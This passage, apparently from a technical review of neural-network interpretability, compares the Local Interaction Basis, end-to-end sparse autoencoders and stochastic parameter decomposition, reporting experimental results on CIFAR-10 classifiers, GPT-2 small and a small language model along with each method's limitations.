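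This count is rough because they looked for directions with incoming edges but no outgoing ones, and expected some false positives. The new basis also had a built-in advantage, because it ranks directions by their influence on the next layer. The irrelevant principal components listed all rank fifteenth or lower by variance, so the strongest activity in these networks did have a downstream effect.

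The difference was smaller when directions were removed. The new basis tended to need slightly fewer directions to keep accuracy above 99.9%, but this varied between networks. Its directions also weren't consistently easier to interpret. The number of directions that followed a single frequency almost entirely was the same for both bases in three networks, slightly lower for the new basis in one (14 against 16) and much higher in another (13 against 5).

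Connections between layers were sparser across attention in all five networks, but sparser across the feedforward block in only three. In one network, the modules mostly matched the separate frequencies, but Bushnaq and colleagues had picked that network for its simplicity and tuned the clustering for it. The other networks gave less clear modules. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that their algorithm does not find modules reliably.

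The best results came from CIFAR-10 classifiers with two hidden layers of 60 units. Connections were sparser than with principal components in every layer of all five networks. In one network, 25 connections between each pair of layers kept accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

One direction in each layer also separated animals from vehicles, a distinction that principal components spread over several directions. In the last layer, this direction ranked a random animal and a random vehicle correctly 93.2% of the time, close to the full network's 94.6%. The label accounted for only 54% of the direction's variance, so the rest could have been noise or a second function. Setting the direction to the average value for the image's true category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles. But these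 classifiers were only a little better than a linear model applied to the pixels.

In GPT-2 small, a token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the first four directions of a middle layer. Most of the other directions were hard to interpret, and principal components were about as hard. In both bases, 80 to 95% of the connections across a layer could be removed before the loss rose by 0.1. The new basis had a slight and inconsistent advantage, and there was no evidence of modules.

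Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their starting assumption fails in language models. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the features must overlap, and no basis can give each one its own direction. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit because their dictionaries can have many more latents than the layer has neurons.

### Autoencoders trained to preserve the output

Ordinary sparse autoencoders learn to minimise squared reconstruction error. Squared error gives the most weight to directions with high variance, whether or not the model uses them, so it has the same weakness as covariance.

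Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the autoencoder's training objective. They fed its reconstruction through the rest of the language model and trained the autoencoder to keep the model's predictions the same, measured by KL divergence. The reconstruction might still produce the right prediction through computations that the model doesn't normally use, so a second version also penalised changes to the activations of later layers.

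The following autoencoders, trained on the same middle layer of GPT-2 small, did similar damage to its predictions.

| What the autoencoder learned to preserve | Latents active per token | Latents in use overall | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

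Training on the output alone did seem to let the model reach its output through different computations. Later activations differed much more from the originals, and a second run learned quite different latents. Adding the penalty on later activations largely fixed both problems but required a few more active latents.

Braun and colleagues mapped the layer 10 latents by similarity and found a region with 593 latents from the ordinary autoencoder and only 2 from the autoencoder that preserved the output and later activations. The 593 had no obvious common theme, but they all pointed partly away from the layer's top principal component. At every position except the first, the researchers then replaced the activity along that component with its value at a token in another text, and the model's predictions hardly changed. The KL divergence was 0.01, lower than for any of the other top 30 components.

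This seems to be the closest anyone has come to showing that changing the objective removes high-variance activity that a model doesn't use. But the component is prominent largely because of extreme activations at the first token, which the test didn't change and the new autoencoder reconstructed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.996, against 0.262 at other positions). The component is therefore not inert, though its exact value on ordinary tokens hardly matters.

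*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* studies this kind of component in ten models and uses a simpler method, which subtracts the top principal component before training the autoencoder and adds it back to the reconstruction. Ordinary autoencoders reconstruct the component from a different set of latents in each training run. In the affected models, subtracting it raised the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

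The paper also identifies a problem with using removal to test importance. In four models, most of the harm from removing one of the top latents came from the part of its contribution outside the top component. The latents that jointly rebuild the component probably cancel one another outside it, so removing one leaves some of the others' contributions uncancelled. A latent can thus seem important because of how the autoencoder represents the activations, even if the model doesn't need it. Setting aside the top component doesn't test relevance either, because the model still receives that component.

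Dan Braun worked on both the Local Interaction Basis and end-to-end autoencoders, so tests by other researchers are especially useful. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained autoencoders normally and added the KL divergence to the objective for only the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical run. This removed 20 to 50% of the extra loss and usually matched full end-to-end training. A tiny correction to a finished autoencoder achieved more than half of the benefit.

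Karvonen's results suggest that much of the gain comes from correcting a simple shared error. Such a small repair should not help so much if ordinary autoencoders were full of irrelevant latents. The repaired autoencoders did better on some benchmarks and worse on others, with a notable drop on a test of whether removing selected latents can rid a classifier of a spurious correlation.

A latent can also match the right feature and still have no downstream effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that up to 77% of the features a degraded autoencoder had recovered, judging by correlation, were causally inert. The figure was 9% in an excellent autoencoder, and some of the inert latents pointed in almost exactly the right direction. Better training reduces the problem, but researchers still have to test individual latents.

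### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* criticises methods that rely on activations alone. Parameter decomposition avoids this reliance by starting from the weights, which determine what the network does with its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that splits all of a network's weights into components that sum to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed on any input.

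The two-neuron example shows why this might remove irrelevant activity. The weights that compute h_1 and h_2 from s and t are the sum of two parts. One adds s to both neurons, and the other adds t to h_1 and subtracts it from h_2. Deleting the part for t leaves y unchanged on every input, so a good decomposition would mark it as unused, no matter how much variance it creates.

The original method used gradients to estimate which components mattered, but it required a lot of computation and was hard to tune. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradients with a direct definition of importance. It splits each weight matrix into subcomponents, each of which responds to activity along one direction and adds activity along another. A subcomponent's causal importance, g, is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how far one can reduce the subcomponent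 on a given input without changing the output.

Small networks learn to predict a value g, between 0 and 1, for each subcomponent. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. It therefore leaves a subcomponent with g = 1 unchanged, but may scale one with g = 0 down by any amount, even to zero. A further penalty pushes every g towards zero, so only subcomponents needed to preserve the output should keep a high g.

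This definition also handles duplicates, which tests that remove one neuron at a time can miss. If two subcomponents do the same job, the method has to mark at least one as important, because if both had a g of zero, some of its random trials would nearly remove both at once.

Both methods recovered the known mechanisms in toy networks, including networks that compute more functions than they have neurons. The later method also succeeded on two harder networks where the earlier one had performed poorly.

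### Decomposing a small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the approach to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, decomposing the 28 million parameters outside the token embeddings. The new method uses random reductions, but it also searches for the most damaging combination of reductions that the predicted importances allow, and trains against it.

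The decomposition was allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents and used about 10,000, with an average of 205 needed per token. In a separate test, allowing eight times as many subcomponents hardly changed the number used, whereas comparable activation-based methods kept adding latents. This suggests that the number used depends on the model and not just on the size of the dictionary.

The method also measures how strongly a subcomponent responds to an input separately from its causal importance, which is whether the output needs it. Covariance cannot distinguish the two. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a subcomponent can respond strongly while later parts of the network suppress its effect, but they did not report how many subcomponents are often active and seldom needed.

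The importance values are also not fully reliable. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the same loss the model had after 12% of its training. A 20-step search for harmful reductions among the supposedly unimportant subcomponents produced a KL divergence of 0.83, and a 320-step search produced 40.2, so reducing some combinations of these subcomponents has a large effect on the output. Complete robustness may be an unrealistic goal, since an extensive search can exploit tiny effects in thousands of subcomponents at once, but Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much better robustness is possible.

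*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* still relies on correlation to group subcomponents into larger components. Its clustering algorithm uses correlations between causal importances at the same token, so, like grouping by shared attribution, it can merge separate mechanisms that the model uses together. It can also miss mechanisms that work across several tokens. In the comments on the post announcing the paper, one of the researchers conceded that the method would have trouble separating circuits that are active on every token, or whose use is perfectly correlated. The researchers rarely used the clusters, because single subcomponents were usually interpretable already, and they did not tune the algorithm carefully.

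The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the paper demonstrates it on a model less than a hundredth the size of Llama-3.1-8B, which Shilov and colleagues studied. One reader doubted that the method suits the most important mechanisms, because these may be active on a large share of tokens. The researchers did find one such mechanism, a pair of subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens and are needed on almost every token.

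Apparently no one has tested end-to-end autoencoders or parameter decomposition in the most direct way, by planting a strongly correlated feature that the output ignores and checking whether the method discards it. The toy networks used to test parameter decomposition had known mechanisms, but the networks needed those mechanisms. For end-to-end autoencoders, the best evidence is still one component in one layer of GPT-2 small.
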